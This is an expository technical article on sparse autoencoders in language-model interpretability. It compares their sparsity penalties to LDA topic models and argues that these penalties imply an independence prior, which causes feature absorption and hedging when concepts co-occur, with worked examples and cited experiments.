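# Structured priors for feature discovery: should dictionary learners model correlation between concepts?

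## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and what they share

A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document in a collection as a mixture of a few recurring themes, which it finds from the words alone. Dictionary learning similarly describes each vector of numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Text analysts have used topic models since about 2000. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now apply dictionary learning to language models, mostly through a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. The standard version of each method treats its themes or directions as occurring more or less independently, but in real text they are correlated. For example, an article about genetics is more likely than most to be about disease as well.

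### Topics and documents

In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, a topic is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, fitted a model with 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles. The most probable words in one topic were "new", "film", "show", "music" and "movie", and they named it Arts. Another, which they named Budgets, had "million", "tax" and "program" at the top. The model itself produces only word probabilities, and some of a topic's probable words can fit its name poorly. The topic they named Education had "school", "students" and "teachers" near the top, but a little lower it also had "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which belong to Haitian politics.

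A document mixes several topics in its own proportions. When Blei and colleagues applied the model to a new article about a Hearst Foundation gift to Lincoln Center and the Juilliard School, it attributed most of the words to four topics: Arts, Budgets, Children and Education. An older model, the mixture of unigrams, allows each document only one topic, so it cannot represent which topics occur together.

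LDA takes the form of a generative process, a recipe that would produce a document if someone followed it:

1. Choose the number of words, N.
2. Draw the document's topic proportions θ₁, θ₂, … (one per topic, none negative, summing to one) from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each of the N words, pick a topic at random with probabilities θ, then pick a word at random from that topic's distribution.

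The model does not use word order. Fitting it means inferring, from the observed words, the topics and proportions that probably produced them. The exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues used an approximation.

### Why Dirichlet proportions are nearly independent

The independence assumption sits in step 2. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter αᵢ for each topic, and its density is proportional to

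θ₁^(α₁−1) × θ₂^(α₂−1) × θ₃^(α₃−1) × …

with one factor per topic. No factor contains the proportions of two topics, so nothing in the formula can make genetics and disease rise together. The only tie between them is the requirement that all the proportions sum to one.

A standard way of simulating the distribution, which Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A Correlated Topic Model of Science*, point to, makes this easier to see. For each topic, draw a positive number gᵢ from a gamma distribution, independently of the others. Then divide each number by the total:

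θᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …)

Suppose there are three topics, genetics, disease and X-ray astronomy, and their draws are 3, 1 and 1. The proportions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the genetics draw were 8 instead, the proportions would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Disease and astronomy shrink by the same factor, so under this distribution, knowing that an article is heavy on genetics does not help predict how the rest of it divides between disease and astronomy.

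Dividing by the total leaves a slight negative correlation, since a larger share for one topic means less for the others. No choice of the αᵢ makes this correlation positive. If all the αᵢ are equal and there are K topics, the correlation between any two is −1/(K−1), or about −0.01 for 100 topics.

LDA uses the Dirichlet largely for convenience. The Dirichlet is conjugate to the distribution that assigns topics to words, so if we knew the topic of every word in a document, the updated distribution over the document's topic proportions would also be a Dirichlet, with the number of words from topic i added to αᵢ. Blei and Lafferty considered the independence assumption unrealistic for real collections, so they gave up conjugacy and used a distribution that has a covariance between topics.

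### Activations as sparse sums of directions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers, the layer's activations. Reading these numbers one at a time rarely works. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore looked for directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron, and wrote each activation vector x as

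x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and zᵢ is the strength with which that direction is present.

Two hypotheses motivate sparse autoencoders. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction, so its activations are roughly sums of these directions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than its layer has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Neither hypothesis is settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several kinds of representation that do not fit the linear hypothesis and treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

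A concept is an underlying factor in the data, present or absent in a given input, that the method tries to recover. A feature is a direction the method has learned, together with an activation value for each input. A feature may match one concept, blend two, or match none. The dictionary is the full set of learned directions, and it usually has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

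With 512 equations and thousands of unknown strengths, infinitely many combinations of strengths reproduce the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice by requiring that only a few strengths differ from zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this is reasonable because a data set may span a great many concepts, while one sentence or image contains very few.

### The sparse autoencoder

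A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and the strengths together. It has two parts, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write in the following form:

encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts b from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix W, adds a second constant vector c, and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output z is the code, the list of feature activations for one input. The support of the code is the set of features whose activation is not zero. For example, the support of the code (0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0.7) consists of features 2 and 5. The decoder rebuilds the input from the columns of D, which are the feature directions.

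Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best code separately for each input. An SAE computes a code in a single pass, which makes training on billions of activations practical. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs for this reason and also because a stronger search might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot read out.

Training adjusts W, D and the constants to minimise

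‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. Ideally, the loss would penalise L0, the number of active features, but a count does not change smoothly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty is used instead, with the known side effect of shrinkage. If a single feature is active with true strength a, the loss is lowest when its activation is a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength even when it has found exactly the right direction.

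The common variants mostly replace this penalty. The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues scaled up to 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty and so avoids that source of shrinkage, but it uses the same number of features on every token, regardless of how much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest activations across n inputs. Some inputs then had a single active feature and others more than 80, and reconstruction improved over TopK at the same average L0. The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the L1 version mainly as a baseline.

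All of these rules restrict how many features are active, or how strongly. None of them takes account of which features are active together.

| | LDA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | The words of a document | The activation vector of a token |
| Building block | Topic: a distribution over words | Feature: a direction in activation space |
| Description of the observation | Topic proportions, which sum to one | Code, mostly zeros, with no fixed sum |
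| Number of building blocks | 100 in the newswire example | Hundreds to millions |

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives the resemblance a mathematical basis by deriving the SAE's loss from a topic model patterned on LDA.

### Priors, factorial and structured

A prior is the probability distribution a model assigns to its hidden quantities before it processes the input. In LDA, the hidden quantities include the topic proportions, and the Dirichlet is their prior. In a dictionary learner, the hidden quantities are the codes. A prior on the codes might give the genetics feature a 10% chance of being active in any science article.

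A factorial prior is a product of one term per feature, p(z) = p₁(z₁) × p₂(z₂) × …, so it treats features as independent. If a genetics feature and a disease feature each have a 10% chance of being active, a factorial prior gives them a 1% chance of being active together. A structured prior lets a feature's activity depend on other features, or on what was active at a neighbouring position in the text. It could give the same pair a 6% chance of being active together while leaving each feature at 10% overall.

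The difference matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose an article is certainly about genetics and contains a few words that are three times as likely if it is also about disease. Under the factorial prior, the odds on disease start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The structured prior assumes that 6 of every 10 genetics articles concern disease, so the odds start at 6 to 4 and the same words raise the probability to about 82%. The factorial prior will produce many false negatives if disease accompanies genetics that often, and the structured prior will produce false positives if it doesn't.

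SAEs rarely come with an explicit prior, but their sparsity rules imply one. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the prior implied by BatchTopK makes all sets of active features of the same size equally probable. Under this prior, genetics is no more likely to appear with disease than with X-ray astronomy.

### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if only one set of features, up to reordering and rescaling, fits the distribution of the data. Renumbering the features, or doubling a feature's direction vector while halving its activations, makes no substantive difference.

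The simplest failure occurs when two concepts always appear together. Let one concept have the direction (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and let them always occur with equal strength. Every data point then lies on the line through (1, 1). The two true directions fit the data perfectly, but so do the single direction (1, 1) and the pair (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. A sparsity penalty does not help, because it favours the single merged direction, which uses one active feature instead of two.

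Ambiguity can also arise when the dictionary is already known. With the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (1, 1) is either the third feature alone or the first two together. The classical condition that rules this out uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, no two codes with at most m active features produce the same vector. The three directions above have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness among codes with at most one active feature, but not among codes with up to two.

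According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs trained on language models learn dictionaries that meet conditions of this sort. The practical evidence is discouraging. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur.

### Correlation in the data, dependence in the prior

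Discussions of "correlated features" often conflate a fact about the data with a choice about the learner. Some concepts in the data may occur together more or less often than chance would predict, and the learner's prior may include a term for such dependence, but either can be true without the other.

A toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024) trains a learner without a structured prior on data that contain correlated concepts. The data have 12 concepts with mutually perpendicular directions. Ten of them occur independently, each with probability 0.15. The other two are a parent, which occurs with probability 0.4, and a child, which occurs with probability 0.6 when the parent is present and never otherwise. Parent and child therefore occur together in 24% of inputs, compared with under 10% if they were independent and had the same individual rates. The learner is an ordinary BatchTopK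 SAE, and its training objective has no term for parent-child relations. One could also train a learner with a structured prior on data whose concepts are all independent, but the extra terms would then have no correlations to model.

A model with a factorial prior can still produce correlated results. An LDA model can assign large shares of both genetics and disease to many articles if their words fit both topics, and one can compute the correlation afterwards, just as one can count how often two SAE features fire together. The prior affects how the model resolves doubtful cases and, through them, which topics or features it learns.

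Topic modellers dropped the independence assumption because it was false of their documents. It is very probably also false of the concepts in a language model's activations, which come from the same kind of text. Dictionary learners may still have reason to keep it, because a false assumption can be useful if it makes the problem easier to solve or helps to single out one set of features, and a richer prior admits more ways of explaining the same data. How much the choice matters depends on what people use SAEs for. Peng and colleagues point to large evaluations in which simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept chosen in advance, and argue that SAEs are strongest at discovering concepts that nobody had specified. Features found this way can't be checked against a list of known concepts, so one that blends two correlated concepts can easily be mistaken for a discovery.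 Should dictionary learners build dependence between concepts into the prior, as topic modellers did, and would the resulting features be easier to interpret without being harder to identify uniquely?

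## How a sparsity penalty assumes that features are independent

The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains a squared error and a penalty, but no probabilities. To find the prior behind it, one can write down a probabilistic model of activations, derive the most probable code for a given activation vector (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), and compare the result with the SAE's loss. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) gives the full calculation, building on *Priors in Time*.

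### From the loss to a prior

Suppose that each activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions plus noise:

x = b + Dz + noise

Let the noise be Gaussian, with variance σ² in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. With x̂ = b + Dz, the density of x given the code is then

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

so a code that reconstructs x more closely makes x more probable. For the prior on the code, whose entries are never negative, take

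p(z) ∝ exp(−μ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)) = exp(−μz₁) × exp(−μz₂) × exp(−μz₃) × …

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this prior factorizes across activations. Each activation follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/μ, independently of the others.

Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

−log p(z | x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + μ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …) + constant

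The most probable code minimises this expression. Multiplying the expression by 2σ² does not change which code minimises it, and gives ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ with λ = 2σ²μ, the SAE loss for one input. In this view, activations shrink by λ/2 because the exponential prior favours smaller values, which pulls every estimate towards zero.

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise. The independence of features comes from the plus signs in the penalty, since any penalty that adds up one term per feature becomes a product of one factor per feature. (The loss also adds up over tokens or image patches, which makes their codes independent of one another in the same way.)

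### Where a pair term would enter

A structured prior would change the penalty but not the squared error. The genetics and disease features from the earlier example can illustrate this. Each is active in 10% of articles, and for simplicity we consider only whether each feature is on or off.

| | Factorial prior | Structured prior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Only genetics | 0.09 | 0.04 |
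| Only disease | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Both active | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The cost of a code is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Under the factorial prior, switching on disease adds log(0.81/0.09) ≈ 2.2 to the cost when genetics is off, and log(0.09/0.01) ≈ 2.2 when it is on. Under the structured prior, it adds about 3.1 when genetics is off and *lowers* the cost by about 0.4 when genetics is on. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for an active feature and 0 otherwise, both cases fit the formula

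cost = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ − J s₁s₂ + constant

where J is 0 for the factorial prior and about 3.5 for the structured one. A dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million such pairs.

The features can still influence one another through the data. With two features, the squared error contains the term 2z₁z₂(d₁·d₂), where d₁·d₂ is the inner product of their directions. If the directions overlap, activating one feature leaves less of the input for the other to reconstruct. This interaction depends only on the angle between the directions, not on how often the two concepts occur together.

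### What TopK assumes instead

A TopK SAE has no penalty to convert into a prior, but its selection rule implies one. As with BatchTopK, this prior makes all sets of the same size equally probable, though TopK allows only sets of exactly k features.

These features are not quite independent. With 10,000 features and k = 50, each feature has a 0.5% chance of being active. If another feature is already active, 49 places remain for 9,999 features, so the chance falls to 0.49%. In a dictionary of M features, the correlation between any two features' on/off states is −1/(M−1), which is tiny and the same for every pair. The same formula applies to LDA's proportions when all the αᵢ are equal, because they also have a fixed total. JumpReLU SAEs usually train with a penalty on L0 itself, which adds the same fixed amount for each active feature, so it also has no term that depends on pairs of features.

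### From LDA to the SAE loss

Girrbach and Akata derive the same loss from topic modelling by modifying LDA until its MAP objective becomes that of an SAE. Their continuous topic model generates an embedding, a vector that represents a whole document or image, whereas LDA generates words.

| | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions | Draw θ from a Dirichlet distribution | The same |
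| Number of items | Draw the number of words | Draw the number of contributions, on average ρ |
| Topic of each item | Pick a topic with probabilities θ | The same |
| Content of each item | Pick a word from the topic's distribution | Draw a vector near the topic's mean direction and multiply it by a random strength |
| Observation | Count the words | Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise |

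The strengths have no counterpart in LDA. Girrbach and Akata include them because proportions that sum to one could not represent every point in the embedding space. Each strength follows a gamma distribution with shape and rate β, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate.

Three assumptions then simplify the model. In the limit, the average number of contributions ρ grows without bound while the shape of each strength shrinks to zero, and their product approaches a constant κ. For example, if ρ is 1,000 and the shape is 0.001, κ is 1. A topic with proportion θᵢ = 0.3 then makes about 300 contributions. The sum of independent gamma draws with the same rate is a gamma draw whose shape is the sum of their shapes, so the topic's total strength has a shape of about 0.3. In general, the shape is κθᵢ.

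They also let the spread around each topic's mean direction go to zero. All of a topic's contributions then point in the same direction, and the embedding becomes a weighted sum of topic directions plus noise. The SAE's decoder computes the same weighted sum, with the topics' total strengths as the code.

The remaining assumption, which they label A3, is that these total strengths are independent across topics once θ is known. It follows that the overall strength s, the sum over all topics, has a gamma distribution with shape κ and is independent of how the topics divide it. Girrbach and Akata then replace the topics' actual shares of s with the proportions θ, so that zᵢ = sθᵢ. In the notation used here, and leaving out the constant vector b, the objective is

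‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σᵢ (1 − αᵢ) log θᵢ

Setting κ = 1 removes the term in log s, and setting every αᵢ = 1 removes the sum at the end. The proportions sum to one, so s equals ‖z‖₁, leaving the squared error plus β‖z‖₁.

The final sum comes from the Dirichlet and has one term per topic. A prior with a covariance between topics, like the one Blei and Lafferty adopted, would put products of pairs in that sum, and no choice of αᵢ would remove them. Relaxing A3 would change the objective one step earlier, because s would no longer separate cleanly from the shares. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that A3 restricts their result to SAEs with independent features, and they suggest extending it with hierarchical SAEs.

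The derivation has a gap because replacing the actual shares with θ is accurate only when κ is large, but the L1 loss requires κ = 1. At κ = 1, the share of a topic with proportion 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so it is often far from 0.5. The L1 loss is therefore the MAP objective of the simplified model, in which z = sθ by definition, and not of the limit that was supposed to lead to it.

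The objective also depends on the choice of variables. Girrbach and Akata maximise over s and θ separately. Maximising over z instead adds (K − 1) log s to the objective through the change of variables, where K is the number of topics. Because all the activations share the factor s, they are not independent under this prior either, and any two have a correlation of about 1/3 when K is large.

Giving s a gamma distribution with shape K fixes both problems and recovers the gamma draws gᵢ, which give a Dirichlet sample when divided by their total. When every shape is 1, the gᵢ are independent exponential variables, and the negative log of their joint density is exactly an L1 penalty. The SAE's code corresponds to the gᵢ before they are divided by their total, and LDA's topic proportions correspond to the result of that division.

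Girrbach and Akata treat TopK separately. Without the limit, a topic may contribute nothing, so its activation has a positive probability of being exactly zero. Finding the MAP estimate would then require searching over all possible supports. They interpret TopK as a shortcut in which the encoder picks a support of fixed size.

### How far the analogy goes

Since a code has no fixed total, independent exponential activations lack even the slight negative correlation of topic proportions.

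Topics also differ from features because they cannot cancel each other. Word probabilities are never negative, so adding a hundred words from a disease topic to an article removes none of its words about genetics. Feature directions can have both positive and negative coordinates, so adding one feature can partly cancel another. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), each with activation 1, add up to (0.4, 0.8), which reduces the component along the first direction from 1 to 0.4.

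The number of features is probably a more important difference. LDA typically models the frequencies of thousands of words with a hundred or so topics, and each word in a document adds evidence about the document's topic proportions, so the prior matters less for long documents. An SAE has more features than its input has dimensions, so many codes fit its single input vector equally well, and the choice among them depends entirely on the prior or the encoder that stands in for it. A false assumption of independence may therefore be more harmful in an SAE than in LDA.

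SAE features do not come with word distributions, so Girrbach and Akata had to fit these with the SAE frozen before merging features into topics and comparing them with those of ordinary topic models. They conclude from their derivation that features are themes that jointly explain an embedding, rather than tools for steering a model. The derivation only weakly supports the claim about steering, because a training objective does not determine what happens when someone adds a feature's direction to a model's activations.

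### What the encoder adds

An SAE's encoder only approximates the MAP estimate. It computes each code in a single pass instead of searching separately for each input, which is called amortised inference. The resulting amortisation gap is the loss of the encoder's code minus the lowest loss that any code could achieve with the same dictionary.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot close this gap in general. Their theorem covers sparse codes with two or more active entries, in settings where a better method could recover the codes. A linear map can turn an 8-dimensional activation vector into 16 numbers, but those numbers still lie in a subspace of at most 8 dimensions, and applying a nonlinearity to each of them is not enough to recover every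 sparse code.

O'Neill and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was over 10% higher than the SAE's. On activations from the language model GPT-2, they measured how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where that feature fires. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they attributed to poor tuning. Their synthetic concepts were uncorrelated, so it remains unclear how large the gap is when concepts tend to occur together.

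The form of the encoder adds further assumptions about where concepts lie in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from each feature's receptive field, the region in which the feature is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, whatever the SAE learns. A feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only when it is among the k strongest, so its region consists of wedges, and the method suits concepts that differ in angle. The fixed k also implies that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

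A companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), describes tests on synthetic clusters, some of which violated these assumptions. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched a cluster poorly when no flat boundary could isolate it, and TopK reconstructed clusters poorly when they had more than k dimensions. The article also presents SpaDE, which activates features according to their distance from the input and produces codes that sum to one, as topic proportions do. SpaDE handled both cases better.

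These assumptions about geometry are separate from the assumption of independence. The encoder may even learn correlations that the penalty does not account for. It cannot find the best code for every input, so training favours an encoder whose errors add little to the loss on the actual data, where genetics and disease do occur together. For instance, the encoder could learn to activate the disease feature more readily when the genetics direction is present.

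### Must a penalty be a prior?

So far we have interpreted the penalty as minus the logarithm of a prior. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* shows that the same penalty can correspond to a different prior if one wants the posterior mean instead of the most probable code. The posterior mean is the average of all possible codes weighted by their posterior probability, and it has the smallest expected squared error. For a signal observed with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior also minimises a squared error plus some penalty, but this penalty is generally not minus the logarithm of that prior.

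In *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, Gribonval and Machart call it a myth that the L1 penalty is especially suited to data drawn from the matching prior. They cite a counter-example with a random dictionary and independent codes drawn from a Laplacian distribution, the two-sided version of the exponential. Ordinary least squares recovers these codes better than any sparse method unless the number of dimensions is at least about 15% of the number of dictionary directions. The 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied falls below this threshold for any dictionary of more than about 3,400 features, although learned dictionaries are not random. The result makes sense because a Laplacian or exponential variable is almost never exactly zero, so codes drawn from the prior that supposedly justifies L1 are not sparse.

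This is a strong objection to taking the exponential shape of the prior literally, but a weaker one to the independence assumption. Gribonval and Machart also consider the simplest case, where each entry of the code is observed directly, with independent noise of equal variance. There, the penalty corresponding to the posterior mean is a sum of one term per entry if and only if the distribution of the observations is a product, which requires a factorial prior. Both readings therefore connect an additive penalty with independence. The proof does not cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, so for SAEs the link is established only under the MAP reading. Even without a probabilistic reading, though, the L1 penalty adds the same amount for activating the disease feature whether or not the genetics feature is already active.

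## What goes wrong when concepts co-occur and the learner assumes independence

When one concept implies another, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by changing what its features represent. Suppose "animal" has direction (1, 0), and "dog", meaning whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, has direction (0, 1). A text about a cat has the activation vector (1, 0), and a text about a dog has (1, 1). The vector (0, 1) never occurs, because every dog is an animal.

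### The cheapest code for a dog

Two different dictionaries reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

| | Separate features | Composite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code for a cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for a dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| L1 cost of a dog | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 cost of a dog | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries incur the same L1 or L0 penalty on cats, but the composite one incurs a smaller penalty on dogs, so the penalty favours it however rare dogs are. Its animal feature has exactly the right direction but does not fire on dogs. This is called absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its content. Someone inspecting the inputs that activate the animal feature would find only animals and would probably label it "animal". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the similar example of a feature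 for female names that does not fire on "Lily". A structured prior could remove the incentive for absorption by not penalising "animal" whenever "dog" is active.

The encoder needs only one row of weights to produce the gap. The row (1, −1) gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. *A is for Absorption* generalises this to a row (1, −δ), where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and adds δ times the animal direction to the dog feature. Reconstruction remains perfect throughout, and the average L1 cost is

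p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability of the parent alone. The cost falls steadily as δ rises. This formula lets the composite direction grow to length 1.41, so a dog's cost drops from 2 to 1. If all directions have length one, a dog costs 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

An SAE with a spare feature can benefit from using it for a composite of two concepts, even when neither concept implies the other. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that fires in place of "red" and "triangle". If each concept occurs independently in 10% of inputs, both occur in 1% of inputs, and the composite reduces the number of active features by one in those inputs. If the two instead occur together in 6% of inputs, the same reduction applies to 6% of inputs. Composites can therefore help without any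 correlation, but when dictionary size is limited, those for correlated concepts help most.

A strong penalty can instead eliminate the specific features. Suppose an input contains k children of the same parent, such as apple, banana and pear, and each child adds its own perpendicular component of length α to the shared "fruit" direction. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, coding the children separately gives a loss of kλ, with no error. Coding only the shared direction gives a loss of λ plus a squared error of kα². *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shared direction has the lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three children and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. In all 30 of the paper's synthetic settings, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The paper calls this absorption too, although here the children lose their features and the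 parent keeps its own.

### From independent to hierarchical concepts

*A is for Absorption* tests whether training finds the lower-loss solution, using four concepts with perpendicular directions and an L1 SAE with four features. One concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. In a second run, one of the rare concepts occurred only alongside the common one. The SAE then showed full absorption for this pair but still recovered the other two. The width, the penalty and the individual rates were the same in both runs, so the dependence must have caused the difference.

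Absorption can occur even when the child concept sometimes appears without the parent. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67 with the child present and at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. Varying the parent's strength also led to partial absorption. The parent feature fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

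The 12-concept experiment with a BatchTopK SAE, described earlier, also produced clear absorption, even though BatchTopK has no L1 penalty. The average input contains 2.14 concepts, but the SAE could activate only 2 features per input. With absorption, the average input needs only 1.90 features, which fits within the limit. If the limit were 2.14, dictionaries with and without absorption would both reconstruct the data perfectly, and the loss would be the same for both. The result may therefore depend on the tight limit as well as on the hierarchy.

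### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so *A is for Absorption* tests one that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. Each prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, lists a few words with their first letters, then another word whose first letter the model has to supply. For each letter, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) provides a reference direction. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and have about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

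In one of these SAEs, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. However, it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting its activation to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. When the S component was removed from its direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect, so the model uses this component to identify the letter.

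The absorption rate measures how often this happens:

1. Find the feature that tracks a given letter, or several if the concept has split, for example into capital and lowercase L.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
3. For each such token, estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
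4. Count the token as a case of absorption if the top feature leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The similarity threshold is lenient. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, so most of the evidence comes from the lead required in step 4.

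Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other small models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed content. The measure also works only up to layer 17, because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since a word fully determines its first letter, so looser relations may well have lower rates.

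### Hedging: too few features

Absorption requires a feature for both the parent and the child. When the dictionary has room for only one of two correlated concepts, the likely result is hedging, where a feature mixes in part of the concept that has no feature of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with a single feature. The first concept occurred in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second occurred with and without it:

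| Relation | Rate of second concept when first is present | Rate when first is absent | Second concept's part in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Positive |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive, or none if the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative |

The signs follow from minimizing squared error. When the feature is off, the SAE's constant vector can supply the second concept's average over those inputs. When the feature is on, the best correction is the second concept's rate over inputs where the feature is on minus its rate over inputs where it is off. This difference is zero for independent concepts, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for positive correlation and −0.1 for negative correlation. A nonzero correction improves reconstruction on average, but the feature then represents a mix of both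 concepts.

Learners can blend correlated concepts even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a parent concept that occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in another 10%. A blend of the two directions gave the lowest loss with or without an L1 penalty. With no penalty, the pure parent direction leaves an average squared error of 0.1, and a blend with about 0.3 parts child to 1 part parent reduces it to 0.07. A strong penalty can discourage blending when the correlation is positive but not hierarchical, because a blended feature also fires on inputs that contain only the second concept, and the penalty on these extra activations outweighs the reduction in error.

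One test for hedging in language models adds 64 features to a trained SAE, then continues training both the original and the extended version on the same tokens. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, its direction should move along the new features' directions. The hedging measure is this movement minus the amount expected for random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure was much higher at widths of 4,096 or less and fell as width increased, but it never reached zero. In one case, a single added feature came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in that direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

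This evidence is indirect, since old features might also move for other reasons, such as a broad feature splitting into narrower ones. Still, the trend with width is what hedging would produce, because hedging increases in narrower dictionaries, while absorption decreases.

### Mixing when L0 is too low

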